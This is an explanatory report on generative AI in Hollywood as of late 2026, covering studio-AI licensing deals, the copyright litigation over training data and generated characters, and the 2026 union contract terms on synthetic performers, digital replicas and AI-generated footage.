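| Parties | Use of characters | Training on the company's material | Payment | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney and OpenAI | More than 200 characters | Barred | Warrants for Disney, which planned to buy $1 billion of shares | Ended before any payment |
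| A24 and Google | None announced | No access to the library | Google reportedly invested $75 million in A24 | Research under way |
| Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and Google | About $40 million per character | Google wants it | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, or billions for many characters | No deal announced |
| CNN and Google | None | CNN's journalism | Undisclosed | Signed in October |

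### What $40 million a character would mean

At $40 million per character, a licence for 100 characters would cost $4 billion. MediaPost noted that an ordinary wide-release film now often costs close to $100 million to make, so the same money would pay for about 40 films. By comparison, Paramount aims to release 30 a year.

Google could afford the $4 billion fee, which is little more than 2 percent of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. It is much less certain that Google would earn the money back. If it charged $20 a month for a service that included the characters, it would need almost 17 million extra subscribers for a year to cover the fee, before paying for any computing. OpenAI decided that Sora was not worth keeping, even though it had tens of millions of potential users and was due to get Disney's characters.

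Google's reported price also looks strange next to other licences. *The Star* reported in 2024 that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, for content from more than a dozen publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*. At Google's reported rate, OpenAI's 200 Disney characters would have cost $8 billion, but OpenAI had offered no cash.

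The $40 million is probably the price of a very popular character. Millions of people might want to make a video with Elsa, but very few would ask for the hundredth character on the list, so Google has no reason to pay the same for both. In that case, 100 characters would cost well below $4 billion. The length of the licence also matters, because $40 million for one year is three times the annual price of $40 million for three years.

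Besides money, Google can offer Hollywood some protection against deepfakes, which worry the industry. In April 2026 YouTube, which Google owns, announced that actors and other celebrities could use its system to find AI-made copies of their faces and ask for the copies to be removed (YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026)). Hollywood's biggest talent agencies helped to refine the system, which protects performers but not cartoon characters.

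Pulliam-Moore argued that the studios should be careful because Google needs Hollywood's approval more than Hollywood needs AI. A studio that takes the money might alienate its workers and its audience, while Google risks very little. This argument is persuasive for Disney, whose business depends on parents trusting its characters. It is weaker for a company that needs cash, such as Skydance, which has $87 billion of debt. Even so, $4 billion would repay less than 5 percent of that debt.

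### The licence that Google did get

On 15 October 2026, CNN agreed to license its journalism to Google. Until 6 October, when Warner Bros. Discovery became part of Skydance, CNN had belonged to Warner Bros. Discovery, one of the businesses that Google had approached. Keys (2026), in *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN*, reported that Google may use CNN's original reporting to train its AI tools. The agreement grew out of a programme for large publishers that Google had announced in December 2025. CNN did not disclose the fee.

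This agreement covers news and does not include *Harry Potter* or Batman, so it should not be counted as the first of the film deals. News differs from film in that a channel employs its reporters and owns most of what they write. News also loses its value quickly, so a publisher has more reason to sell it while somebody wants it. Still, the deal shows that Skydance has no objection in principle to selling training rights to Google. By early December, no major studio had announced a licence with Google for its films or characters.

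### Amazon, which owns a studio

Amazon bought MGM in 2022, so it does not have to negotiate with Hollywood for a film library. It also owns data centres, a streaming service and a large stake in OpenAI. In August 2025, Amazon MGM Studios set up a small group called AI Studio, led by the executive Albert Cheng, to build tools for its own productions. The tools are meant, among other things, to keep a character looking the same from shot to shot and to stop unreleased material from ending up in other companies' models.

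Amazon has so far relied on outside film-makers for its best-known uses of AI, especially Jon Erwin's *House of David* and *Moses*. Its own experiments on Prime Video have gone less well. In December 2025 it withdrew an AI-generated recap of the series *Fallout* after viewers noticed it had placed a scene from 2077 in the 1950s. Around the same time, it removed AI-generated English voices from the Japanese series *Banana Fish* because viewers and voice actors complained. Both were cheap additions to finished programmes and failed because nobody had checked them properly.

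Owning both a studio and a stake in an AI company creates a conflict of interest that a licence does not. In June 2026, Amazon dropped a nearly finished film about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Next Web reported that it did so because the film was unflattering to OpenAI, in which Amazon was investing $50 billion. If so, Amazon decided that a film that probably cost tens of millions of dollars was not worth the trouble it might cause with OpenAI. Google has far less power over A24, but a director there who wants to make a film critical of Google may now wonder how the studio will respond.

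### Whether the major studios stayed on the sidelines

AFP's statement in July that the five major studios had "officially" stayed on the sidelines was close to the truth if it meant that they had no large partnership with an AI company in force that month, since Disney was then between its agreements with OpenAI and Adobe. It would be wrong to read it as saying that the studios were keeping AI out of their work.

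A court case offers some evidence that studios use AI themselves. In the copyright suit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have brought against the image generator Midjourney, a judge ordered the three studios to hand over some data on their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader demands (Law360, *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*). Midjourney was still pressing them for more in July (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). The order does not reveal how much AI the studios use, but the dispute would have little point if they used none.

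Warner Bros. was probably involved with AI all along. It owned *The Wizard of Oz* and took part in the Sphere version, which opened in August 2025 and is still one of the most prominent uses of Google's AI on a Hollywood film. Paramount has been open about its intentions for AI since David Ellison took over that same month. Both studios now belong to Skydance, which has set out what it hopes to save but has not announced a partnership with an AI video company comparable to Lionsgate's.

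Universal fits AFP's description better. In 2025 it began adding a notice to its film credits that forbids using the films to train AI, and it has not announced a licence for its characters. Its parent company has been less cautious in television, where Peacock offers the AI version of Andy Cohen. Universal may simply be waiting for a better offer, and having the Minions to license puts it in a good position to wait.

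Sony has also avoided partnerships, although Tony Vinciquerra, who then ran its film business, told investors in 2024 that it would use AI to make films more efficiently. In 2026 fans found AI-generated images in the official art book for Sony's *Spider-Man: Brand New Day*. The film made $2 billion, but most of the audience had bought tickets before they could have known about the images, so its earnings do not prove that audiences forgave the studio. Pulliam-Moore suspects that no studio wants to be the first to test how a film does when the public knows in advance that Google's AI helped make it.

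While talking to AI companies, the studios have also continued to oppose them in court. In November 2026, a few days before Disney announced its alliance with Adobe, Hollywood sided with *The New York Times* in its copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft (Fischer, 2026, *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft*).

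## Copyright in training data, characters and generated footage

Studios that work with AI companies face three copyright questions: whether a developer may train a model on films without permission, whether a generated picture copies a protected character, and whether a studio can own footage that AI produced. The answers do not depend on each other. A court could find that a developer trained its model lawfully and still hold it liable for the model's pictures of Darth Vader. A studio could also use a model trained entirely on licensed films and own none of the resulting footage. By early December 2026, American law gave a fairly clear answer only to the ownership question.

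### Training on films without permission

The owner of a film has the exclusive right to copy it. A developer copies films when it collects training data, so it needs either a licence or a legal exception. AI companies rely on fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) lists the four factors that judges weigh in each case: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it.

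If a developer copied every Pixar film to train a video model that it sells by subscription, the films' imaginative nature would count against it, because copyright protects imaginative work more strongly than factual work. Copying the films in full would also count against it, although judges sometimes accept complete copying, as they did when Google scanned whole books to make them searchable. The questions of purpose and market are harder. Judges favour a "transformative" use, which has a new purpose and does not simply replace the original. The developer would say that it only extracted patterns of light and movement. Pixar would reply that the developer used its films to build a product for making animated films.

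American judges have made three main rulings on AI training, none of them about film.

| Case | What the developer used | Ruling on fair use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Books, to train a chatbot | Training was fair; keeping a library of pirated books was not | Settled |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Books, to train a language model | Fair, on the evidence these authors presented | Ruling stands; another claim remains |
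| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Summaries of legal points, to train a search tool | Not fair | Appeals court upheld it in September |
| *New York Times* and others v. OpenAI | News articles and books, to train chatbots | None yet | Both sides have asked the judge to decide |

The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases sat in the same San Francisco court and ruled two days apart in June 2025, but they disagreed substantially. William Alsup called Anthropic's training "spectacularly" transformative. Vince Chhabria thought training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. Meta won only because "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments", according to a passage quoted by the law firm McDermott, and the order binds only 13 authors. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises Chhabria's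 view as "usually not fair use".

The ruling against Ross Intelligence is the first by an American appeals court on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross built a search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Its contractor used thousands of Westlaw's short summaries of legal points to write about 25,000 training memos, and the lower court found that Ross had infringed 2,243 of those summaries. Ross advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the case was "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

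It is uncertain how much this decision helps the studios. Ross's tool only found passages in existing court opinions, and the judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case. Lawyers still expect others to test the reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross had copied material with little creativity and competed more directly with its owner than the big AI companies do. Films are far more creative than legal summaries, which favours the studios, but few AI companies compete with a particular film as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw. The decision also does not bind judges in California, where the studios have sued.

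The OpenAI case in New York should produce the next important ruling. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department took OpenAI's side on training, arguing that a model learns statistical patterns from text and does not reproduce what the text expresses, and that only a few rich companies could afford compulsory licence fees. The rights holders do not deny that ChatGPT has many new uses. They say that an innovative product can still substitute for the works it learned from, and they hope to win the first federal finding that training a generative model is not transformative, according to Whitford (2026), in *US copyright owners seek fresh take on transformative fair use*. On 29 October Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, filed a brief supporting them, and Hollywood added its support a few days later.

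The Justice Department's argument is weaker when applied to video. The department says that a language model and a newspaper article have different purposes, since the model is an interactive tool and the article informs or entertains readers. But a video model mainly produces video, which people watch for much the same reasons they watch films. The department wrote only about text, and it also said that the law should protect creators from AI output that infringes their work.

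Hollywood's AI deals have become relevant to the fourth factor. If developers regularly pay for training data, a developer that takes it free deprives the owner of a fee. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this argument, reasoning that the owner loses a fee only if the law requires one. But the appeals court that covers New York counted lost licence fees as harm in a 1994 case against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. Copyright Alliance relies on that case and says that a robust market in training licences already exists. The deals it cites are mostly in music, news and photography. Lionsgate's agreement with Runway is one of the few film examples, while Disney's agreement with OpenAI would add little support because it barred training.

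A victory for OpenAI would make a studio's library worth less to Google, but it would still have some value because a studio can supply clean, high-resolution copies, separate soundtracks and unused takes that a developer cannot collect from the internet. If OpenAI loses, the studios can ask for more, and developers that have already trained on their films may owe them money.

### When a generated picture copies a character

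American copyright protects a distinctive character separately from any one film. The leading case in California, *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), concerned a man who sold replicas of the Batmobile. The appeals court treated the car as a character because it has a recognisable appearance, keeps the same main traits from one story to the next, and is distinctive. A generic character, such as a tired detective in a raincoat, would fail that test, so anybody can use one.

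A generated picture can infringe the copyright in a character even if it is not an exact copy and the user never typed the character's name. A request for a grumpy green ogre with trumpet-shaped ears may well produce something close enough to Shrek to infringe. Fair use can excuse some pictures, such as parodies, but training a model lawfully does not make an infringing picture lawful. It is also unclear whether the user or the AI company made the copy, and AI companies prefer to blame the user.

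Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, in Hollywood's first big case against an AI company. In their complaint, the studios called its image generator a "bottomless pit of plagiarism" and included pictures it had produced of Darth Vader, Elsa and the Minions. They accused Midjourney of copying their works to train its models and of copying them again whenever it generated such pictures. Warner Bros. Discovery sued that September over Superman, Bugs Bunny and other characters, and the court has since combined the cases.

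The pictures give the studios an advantage that the authors suing Anthropic did not have. Those authors never claimed that Anthropic's chatbot gave users copies of their books, and Alsup said such a claim would have made theirs a different case. A judge who sees a nearly perfect Elsa will find it harder to accept that the model learned only general facts about drawing.

Midjourney says its training is fair use and its users are responsible for respecting other people's rights. It also argues that the studios use AI tools themselves, so it has demanded their records. If Disney uses a model that another company trained on unlicensed pictures, that might embarrass Disney, but it would not show that Midjourney's own copying was fair.

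The studios won a more useful order on 29 September 2026. Midjourney must give their lawyers a complete copy of the images and video it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that the copy must include the captions, and that a named person must swear that Midjourney left nothing out. Copyright owners usually have to infer what a developer trained on from its model's output, but the studios' experts can search the training data directly, for example for frames from *Frozen*, and check whether the captions say "Elsa".

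Midjourney is also trying to narrow the case by defeating the studios' claim of contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging others to infringe. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited this kind of liability in a case about Cox, an internet provider that record companies blamed for its customers' piracy. Midjourney says the ruling defeats the studios' claim. The studios answer that it still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The comparison seems strained, since Cox carried files that its customers had found elsewhere, whereas Midjourney's own computers make the pictures. The judge had not decided the issue by mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins on it, the claims about its own copying will remain, and the court has yet to rule on fair use.

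Disney and Universal probably want a court order against Midjourney more than they want money. American law allows at most $150,000 in statutory damages for each wilfully infringed work, however many copies are made. The studios listed about 150 works, so the maximum would be about $22.5 million. An order that stopped Midjourney from drawing their characters, or from using its present models at all, would matter much more to both sides.

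The same three studios sued the Chinese company MiniMax in September 2025 over its video generator, Hailuo, which it had advertised as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The slogan may hurt MiniMax, since Ross's advertisements against Westlaw helped show that Ross wanted to replace the product it had copied. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) still listed the case in late March.

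### The dispute over Seedance

ByteDance released its video model Seedance 2.0 in the second week of February 2026. Within days, people were sharing generated clips of famous characters and actors fighting. The best-known clip shows Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt brawling on a rooftop for 15 seconds. The Irish director Ruairí Robinson posted it and said he had typed only a two-line prompt.

This clip frightened Hollywood badly, but it is a poor example of copyright infringement. Nobody owns a copyright in Cruise's face, and the scene does not come from an existing film. Cruise and Pitt could use state likeness laws, but those give the studios no claim. The studios had a much better case over clips of Marvel and Star Wars characters, which Disney complained about in the first cease-and-desist letter. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount, Netflix and Sony soon sent their own letters. According to the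 European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026), ByteDance promised Disney better safeguards without explaining them, and Sony asked it to remove Sony's works from the training data.

The Motion Picture Association (MPA) followed with a cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance on 20 February. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* reported that it was the association's first to a major AI company. The MPA accused ByteDance of "pervasive and widespread infringement" and gave examples. It objected to the model's training as well as the clips it generated. The association said it needed "far more than general statements" and wanted written confirmation by 27 February of the specific steps ByteDance had taken.

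By 6 March nobody had filed a notable lawsuit over Seedance 2.0, and ByteDance and the MPA were soon negotiating. On 17 August the MPA announced their memorandum of understanding. ByteDance agreed to maintain strong safeguards on Seedance and its image model, Seedream, and to keep working with the MPA as the technology changes. According to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), the agreement applies worldwide and covers TikTok, TikTok's separate American business, the video editor CapCut and the creative app Dreamina, among other services. The MPA's chief executive, Charles Rivkin, called the safeguards "meaningful". Both sides said that newer versions, including Seedance 2.5, already protected copyright better.

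Neither side has said what the safeguards are. Blocking a character's name is not enough, because people quickly learn to describe Spider-Man without naming him. Checking each finished clip for resemblance catches more, but it requires a list of characters and a decision about how much resemblance to allow. The companies have not published such a list, a target for how many clips the filters should catch, or a penalty for failure. Without these, an outsider cannot tell whether ByteDance is keeping its promise.

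The training complaint also remains open. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* noted that the pact mostly covers what Seedance produces and is not a licensing deal, so ByteDance does not appear to be paying the studios for any of their films it may have trained on. The article partly attributed Hollywood's decision to negotiate to the difficulty of pursuing ByteDance in American courts. That is only partly convincing, since the studios sued MiniMax, which is also Chinese. TikTok's huge American audience may have mattered more, because it gives ByteDance a reason to stay on good terms with the studios and the studios a reason to want quick results.

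Companies other than ByteDance also sell access to Seedance. Until 14 August, three days before the announcement, Lionsgate's partner Runway offered unlimited use of Seedance 2.5, the latest version, to customers who bought its new Max plan. The major studios, but not Lionsgate, had already alleged mass infringement over the model. Runway's customers get ByteDance's safeguards if these are built into the model, but Runway has to supply its own if they are filters in ByteDance's apps.

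### Who owns footage that AI produced

In the United States, copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author, and the US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. This settled that a machine cannot be an author, but left open how much a person has to contribute to a work made with AI for it to be protected.

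The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result to own the copyright in it, because the same words can produce very different pictures. It had already refused to register the AI-generated part of a prize-winning picture by Jason Allen, who said he had entered at least 624 prompts. However, people do own any work of their own that remains visible in the result, and they can own the creative way they select, arrange or alter generated material. In 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture whose maker had regenerated chosen areas about 35 times, but the registration covers only the selection and arrangement.

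If a studio generates a clip of a flooded city at dawn from a text prompt and puts it into a film unchanged, nobody owns that clip, and a rival could use it in another film. The rival could not copy the rest of the film, because people wrote the script and edited the shots together. A generated clip of Shrek would give the studio that owns him more protection, since the copyright in the character still applies.

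This difference favours companies with famous characters over newcomers. Lionsgate and Runway plan to develop new characters together, and if software alone generates a character's appearance, other companies may be free to copy it. A human artist can solve most of this problem by drawing the character before anyone uses the software.

When a studio films an actor and generates the background, as Jon Erwin did with Ben Kingsley in Pharaoh's palace, it owns the filmed performance, because people directed, lit and shot it. It also owns the way its artists combined the performance with the rest of the picture. It may not own the generated carvings on the columns. Copying the whole shot still infringes because it includes Kingsley's performance, but copying only the palace probably does not, unless the model closely followed a designer's drawing that is still recognisable on screen.

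A shot that a crew films and an editor then retouches raises the fewest copyright problems. If software removes a microphone from the frame or warms the light on a face, the shot remains the work of the people who made it, and the Copyright Office treats the change much like any other editing on a computer. But ownership doesn't depend only on the type of tool. If an editor uses the same software to generate a missing close-up of a letter, the result is a new shot, and the studio may own little of it beyond its place in the scene.

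Anyone who registers a film must disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. American owners normally have to register a work before they can sue over it, and they can lose the registration if they knowingly include false information in the application. A producer therefore needs to know which shots contain AI-generated material. Keeping track is manageable for a film like *Young Washington*, which has about 100 such shots, but harder for a long series whose effects companies all use different tools.

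### What this means for a studio's choice of tools

Copyright ownership matters most for images that audiences will see. A studio loses almost nothing if it cannot copyright a storyboard, because it does not sell storyboards. For the finished film, it has good reason to prefer tools that start from footage or drawings, such as InterPositive's, over tools that start from a text prompt, and to keep the original takes and sketches, which are the best proof of what people contributed.

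Uncertainty about whether training is legal also affects which AI supplier a studio chooses. A studio that only uses a model did not copy the films in the model's training data, so the owners of those films would normally sue the developer. But a court could order the developer to withdraw the model halfway through a production. The photography company Evox is already suing Runway and two other companies, which it accuses of using at least 100,000 car photographs without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Adobe says it trains its Firefly models on licensed and out-of-copyright material, and it offers to cover some business customers' legal costs. This makes Adobe an easier choice for Disney to defend, even if another company's pictures look better.

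A studio is responsible for whatever appears in the films it releases, whichever model it used. If a generated crowd scene includes a small robot that looks like R2-D2, Disney can sue the studio that released the film. A custom model trained on the studio's own characters makes such accidents less likely, but the underlying general model was trained on many other companies' films, so somebody still has to check the final frames. If a studio uses a platform such as Runway, which sells several developers' models, it also has to decide which models its crews may use.

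Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have to be more careful than most studios about which AI suppliers they use. Midjourney's lawyers are looking for evidence that the three studios use AI developed in the same way as Midjourney's, and any contract with such a supplier would be evidence of that.

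## What the union contracts of 2026 allow and forbid

Union contracts determine whom a studio has to consult and pay when it uses AI, while copyright law determines what it may copy and own. Between April and June 2026, writers, actors and directors each ratified a new contract with the AMPTP, which bargains for the studios and streamers. None of the contracts bans generative AI. The contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so a start-up that generates every character and employs no union members can ignore them.

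### What counts as a synthetic performer

The contract of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. It defines a synthetic performer narrowly, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Generative AI must have created the character, for a role in which the producer has hired no human. The character must look convincingly like a human performer, which excludes a talking dragon, for example, but it must not resemble an identifiable performer. No human may supply its voice. The union had in mind characters like Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose makers caused an uproar in 2025 by promoting her to the film industry.

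Since 2023, a producer who wants to use a synthetic performer has had to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain with it. In the new contract, producers also accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they do not intend to give a synthetic performer a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.

The producer has to show this value in comparison with a digital replica as well as a live actor. Suppose a script calls for a man to fall from a burning tower, which no actor or stunt performer can safely do. The danger alone would not justify generating the man, because a replica of a real actor could fall just as convincingly, and the actor would have to consent and get paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, made this argument in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, saying there was very little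 difference between what replicas and synthetic performers can do.

If he is right, almost no synthetic performer could pass the test on what appears on screen, and producers would have to argue on other grounds, most likely financial ones. A producer could say that generating a minor character paid for a better battle scene, which added value to the film. The union would presumably reply that saving money does not count as adding value. According to TheWrap's sources, the two sides did not agree on a definition, so the first arbitrator to hear such a case may have to supply one.

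### What happens when a producer wants one

The producer notifies SAG-AFTRA, and the two sides bargain on a fixed schedule. If they fail to agree, the union can go to arbitration and ask for damages. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month. That is a nuisance for a producer who has already booked a soundstage and a cast, but much less so for one who plans the character a year ahead.

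The damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned. Actors' minimum pay is low compared with a film's budget: the minimum for a day's acting is about $1,280, so a ten-day part costs roughly $13,000. If the union could recover only that sum, a producer caught breaking the rule would pay no more than if they had hired an actor.

Before the negotiations, many people expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly tax", under which a producer who replaced an actor with a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what a union actor would have earned in the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider it, because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The tax would have removed much of the financial reason to replace an actor, but it would also have let any producer do so at a known price. Nobody knows the price in advance under the system the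 two sides chose, and Crabtree-Ireland regards that uncertainty as a deterrent in itself.

### Copies of real actors

The rules on digital replicas are more detailed, probably because studios already make such replicas. The contract distinguishes between replicas that a producer makes of someone working on the film and those that exist independently, such as a scan an actor already owns. Both generally require the performer's consent.

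A newcomer with two lines who needs the job will probably find it much harder than a star to refuse a digital replica. In *A.I. Consent* (2024), SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer can decline to hire somebody who will not agree to one. The new contract requires the producer to have an "articulable business reason" for wanting a scan, but the producer does not have to volunteer it.

Making a replica used to require scanning the actor, but a model can now learn a face from the film's own footage. The contract now gives these "no scan" replicas the same protection as scanned ones. It also requires producers to limit who has access to replicas. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same obligations.

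A producer can use a replica to alter a performance without asking the actor again, provided the result stays within what the actor performed or what the script contained. Previously, a producer could rewrite the script after filming and claim that the new lines were "scripted". Now only a script that the actor had received by the last day of filming the scene counts. If an actor said "I forgive you" on set and the studio later wants to change the line to "I never loved you", it has to ask the actor.

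Producers who use an independently created replica must now pay at least the daily minimum. They also owe residuals (the payments performers get when a film is shown again) if a human performance of the same kind would have earned them. Previously, the producer and the actor could agree on any fee.

The biggest gap in the 2023 contract was dubbing, because a producer could make an actor's replica speak Spanish or Korean without the actor's permission. The new contract requires consent, but only for productions that begin filming on or after 1 July 2027. A streamer that starts filming a series in June 2027 can still dub it without consent in 2029.

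The union also secured a limit on the use of replicas during strikes. If a use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work, a producer may not use the replica while the actor is on strike. Without this rule, a studio with good replicas could have kept making some scenes during a strike.

### What writers kept from 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. It keeps all the AI protections of 2023, which the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists for members. The most important is that AI cannot be a writer, so a company cannot treat AI output as a writer's work.

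In the writers' contract, the rules on AI-generated scripts mostly affect pay and credit. Suppose a studio uses a chatbot to produce a screenplay, then hires a writer to fix it. A rewrite pays less than a first draft, and the person who does it may have to share the credit. Under the contract, the chatbot's version does not count as an earlier draft, so the studio must treat the writer as the first one on the film. It must also tell the writer that AI produced the script.

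Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require them to. The terms restrict executives much less before they hire anyone. For example, a producer can ask a chatbot for fifty ideas about lighthouses, choose one and bring it to a writer. The guild's advice to members goes beyond these terms. It tells them, for instance, to refuse AI transcription of a pitch meeting, because a transcript would give the company written material it had not paid for.

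### Whether a studio needs permission to license scripts

Accounts of the new term on AI training differ. Cord Cutters News' *The Writers Guild of America Reaches a Deal Over AI*, written before the full terms were available, predicted licensing requirements for companies using AI tools that draw on existing scripts. The guild's web page is also confusing, because it tells members that companies must give written notice, "including any remuneration for writers", which readers could easily take to mean that writers are owed something.

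Under the contract text that WGA (2026) published, a company can license scripts for AI training without the guild's permission and without paying the writers. It must notify the guild in writing and, if the guild asks, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

Even the duty to notify applies only if the company grants the licence to an unaffiliated business, receives compensation for it, and grants it for training a commercially available, public-facing system to create new material. It is unclear whether the duty covers finished films, because the contract refers to "literary material", while WGA's summary for members also includes the productions based on it. A studio that licensed only its films might argue that it had licensed no scripts. The guild could answer that a film's dialogue is the script, but the contract prevails over the guild's summary if the two conflict.

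Since 2023, the guild has reserved the right to argue that using writers' work to train AI breaks its contract or the law.

SAG-AFTRA's contract has nearly the same term for performances. The directors' contract has one too, but reports of it differ. The Miami Herald described a duty to notify the guild, while *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* reported that the studios would bargain about any compensation due. "Bargain" may be too strong, because the second article also called the term consistent with the other two unions' contracts, in which the studios promised only to discuss payment.

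### What directors control

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) agreed to a four-year contract with the AMPTP on 9 June, and voting closed on 25 June. According to DGA (2026), the contract renews the 2023 guarantee that a person must do guild members' work, and it gives directors control over AI-generated footage. *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (DGA, 2026), a summary for television directors, states the principle as "footage is footage", meaning that a director directs a shot whether it comes from a camera or a computer.

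This right is useful because generated footage often arrives after filming, when a television director may have moved on to another job. It now applies, for example, when an editor wants to generate a close-up that nobody filmed. A studio must also disclose, while negotiating to hire a director, whether and how it will use AI on the project, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details, Including 24% Increase in Health Plan*.

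The studio only has to consult the director before using generative AI in the creative parts of a film. If a director wants a storm filmed at sea and the studio prefers to generate it, the studio can probably insist after hearing the director's objections. The director would then decide what the generated storm looks like.

The employers will also pay for a programme to train DGA members to use AI, which should be running by the end of 2026. The guild failed to get a share of the revenue from AI services that studios license for public use, such as the one Disney had planned with OpenAI. According to TheWrap, the AMPTP argued that studios had not yet worked out how to make money from such licences and did not want to negotiate over hypothetical ones. News of Google's approach to three of the major studios came less than three months later.

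### Crews and animation workers

Most people on a film set belong to other unions, which did not negotiate in 2026. The International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) represents camera crews, editors, costume makers and many others. Its main Hollywood contract, signed in 2024, lasts until 31 July 2027. Studios can require IATSE members to use AI, but they cannot make a member write prompts in a way that displaces another worker covered by the contract.

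That protection is limited because it is hard to show that anyone displaced workers who were never hired. If an artist uses AI to generate a palace, for example, the carpenters who might have built it never had the job. The clause better protects an existing team, for example if a studio told one editor to automate another editor's work. The Teamsters, who represent drivers and location managers, also signed a contract in 2024 that expires on the same day as IATSE's.

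The Animation Guild, a branch of IATSE, ratified its contract in December 2024. Studios must tell artists when they are required to use generative AI, and artists can ask to discuss alternatives. The guild did not get a ban on generative AI or a minimum number of artists per production, and some members of its own negotiating committee opposed the deal because of the AI terms. Animators have more reason than most to worry, because software that draws a background does their whole job.

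Voice actors in television animation belong to SAG-AFTRA but work under a separate contract. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) describes mandatory, regular meetings with producers about AI, including how to track the use of digital replicas. Tracking is a practical problem because an actor may never hear the episode that uses a copy of their voice.

### Generating a crowd

Suppose a director needs 1,000 spectators in a stadium, and the contract requires the production to fill the first 50 places with background actors on union terms. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024), issued under the previous contract, told members that humans must fill the required places and that a producer cannot use replicas to avoid hiring them, so the dispute is about the other 950 places.

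The studio could copy the 50 people it has hired. If the copies are digital replicas, each person must consent to a clearly described use, and the new contract applies the same rule when the software works from ordinary footage. To use the copies in another film, the studio needs consent again and usually has to pay more.

In the 2024 bulletin, the union answered background actors who feared they would get one day's pay for a scan and nothing for the many days a complicated scene can take. It did not promise extra pay, but replied that producers would have little reason to make expensive replicas when they had to hire the humans anyway. The argument was reasonable in 2024, but cheap AI crowds have since weakened it, and it never protected actors beyond the number producers were required to hire.

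The studio could also invent all 950 people, and would then need nobody's consent. SAG-AFTRA is entitled to notice only if the figures count as synthetic performers, which depends on whether a spectator in row 40 has a "role". The studio could argue that no human lost the part, because it would otherwise have filled row 40 with ordinary computer effects, as film-makers have done for decades. That argument is weaker for figures closer to the camera, such as a woman who weeps in the front row for five seconds, because a production would normally hire a person to play her.

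### Generating a supporting character

Suppose a producer wants to generate both the face and voice of a hotel clerk who appears in six scenes of a thriller. The new rule, which is meant for such cases, requires the producer to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain. The producer would have great difficulty showing that a generated clerk adds anything a human clerk could not. A character who is artificial in the story, such as a hologram at the hotel desk, would be easier to justify. Crabtree-Ireland listed a synthetic character among the reasons producers offer.

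A producer doesn't need any individual's consent to use a synthetic performer, such as an invented clerk, and nobody is automatically entitled to payment. The union can bargain for "consideration", which can include more than money, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024). For example, the union might ask the producer to hire humans for other parts. If the producer goes ahead without an agreement, the union can seek damages. The agents' summary does not mention a power to stop the film, so a rich studio could in principle use the clerk and pay damages later.

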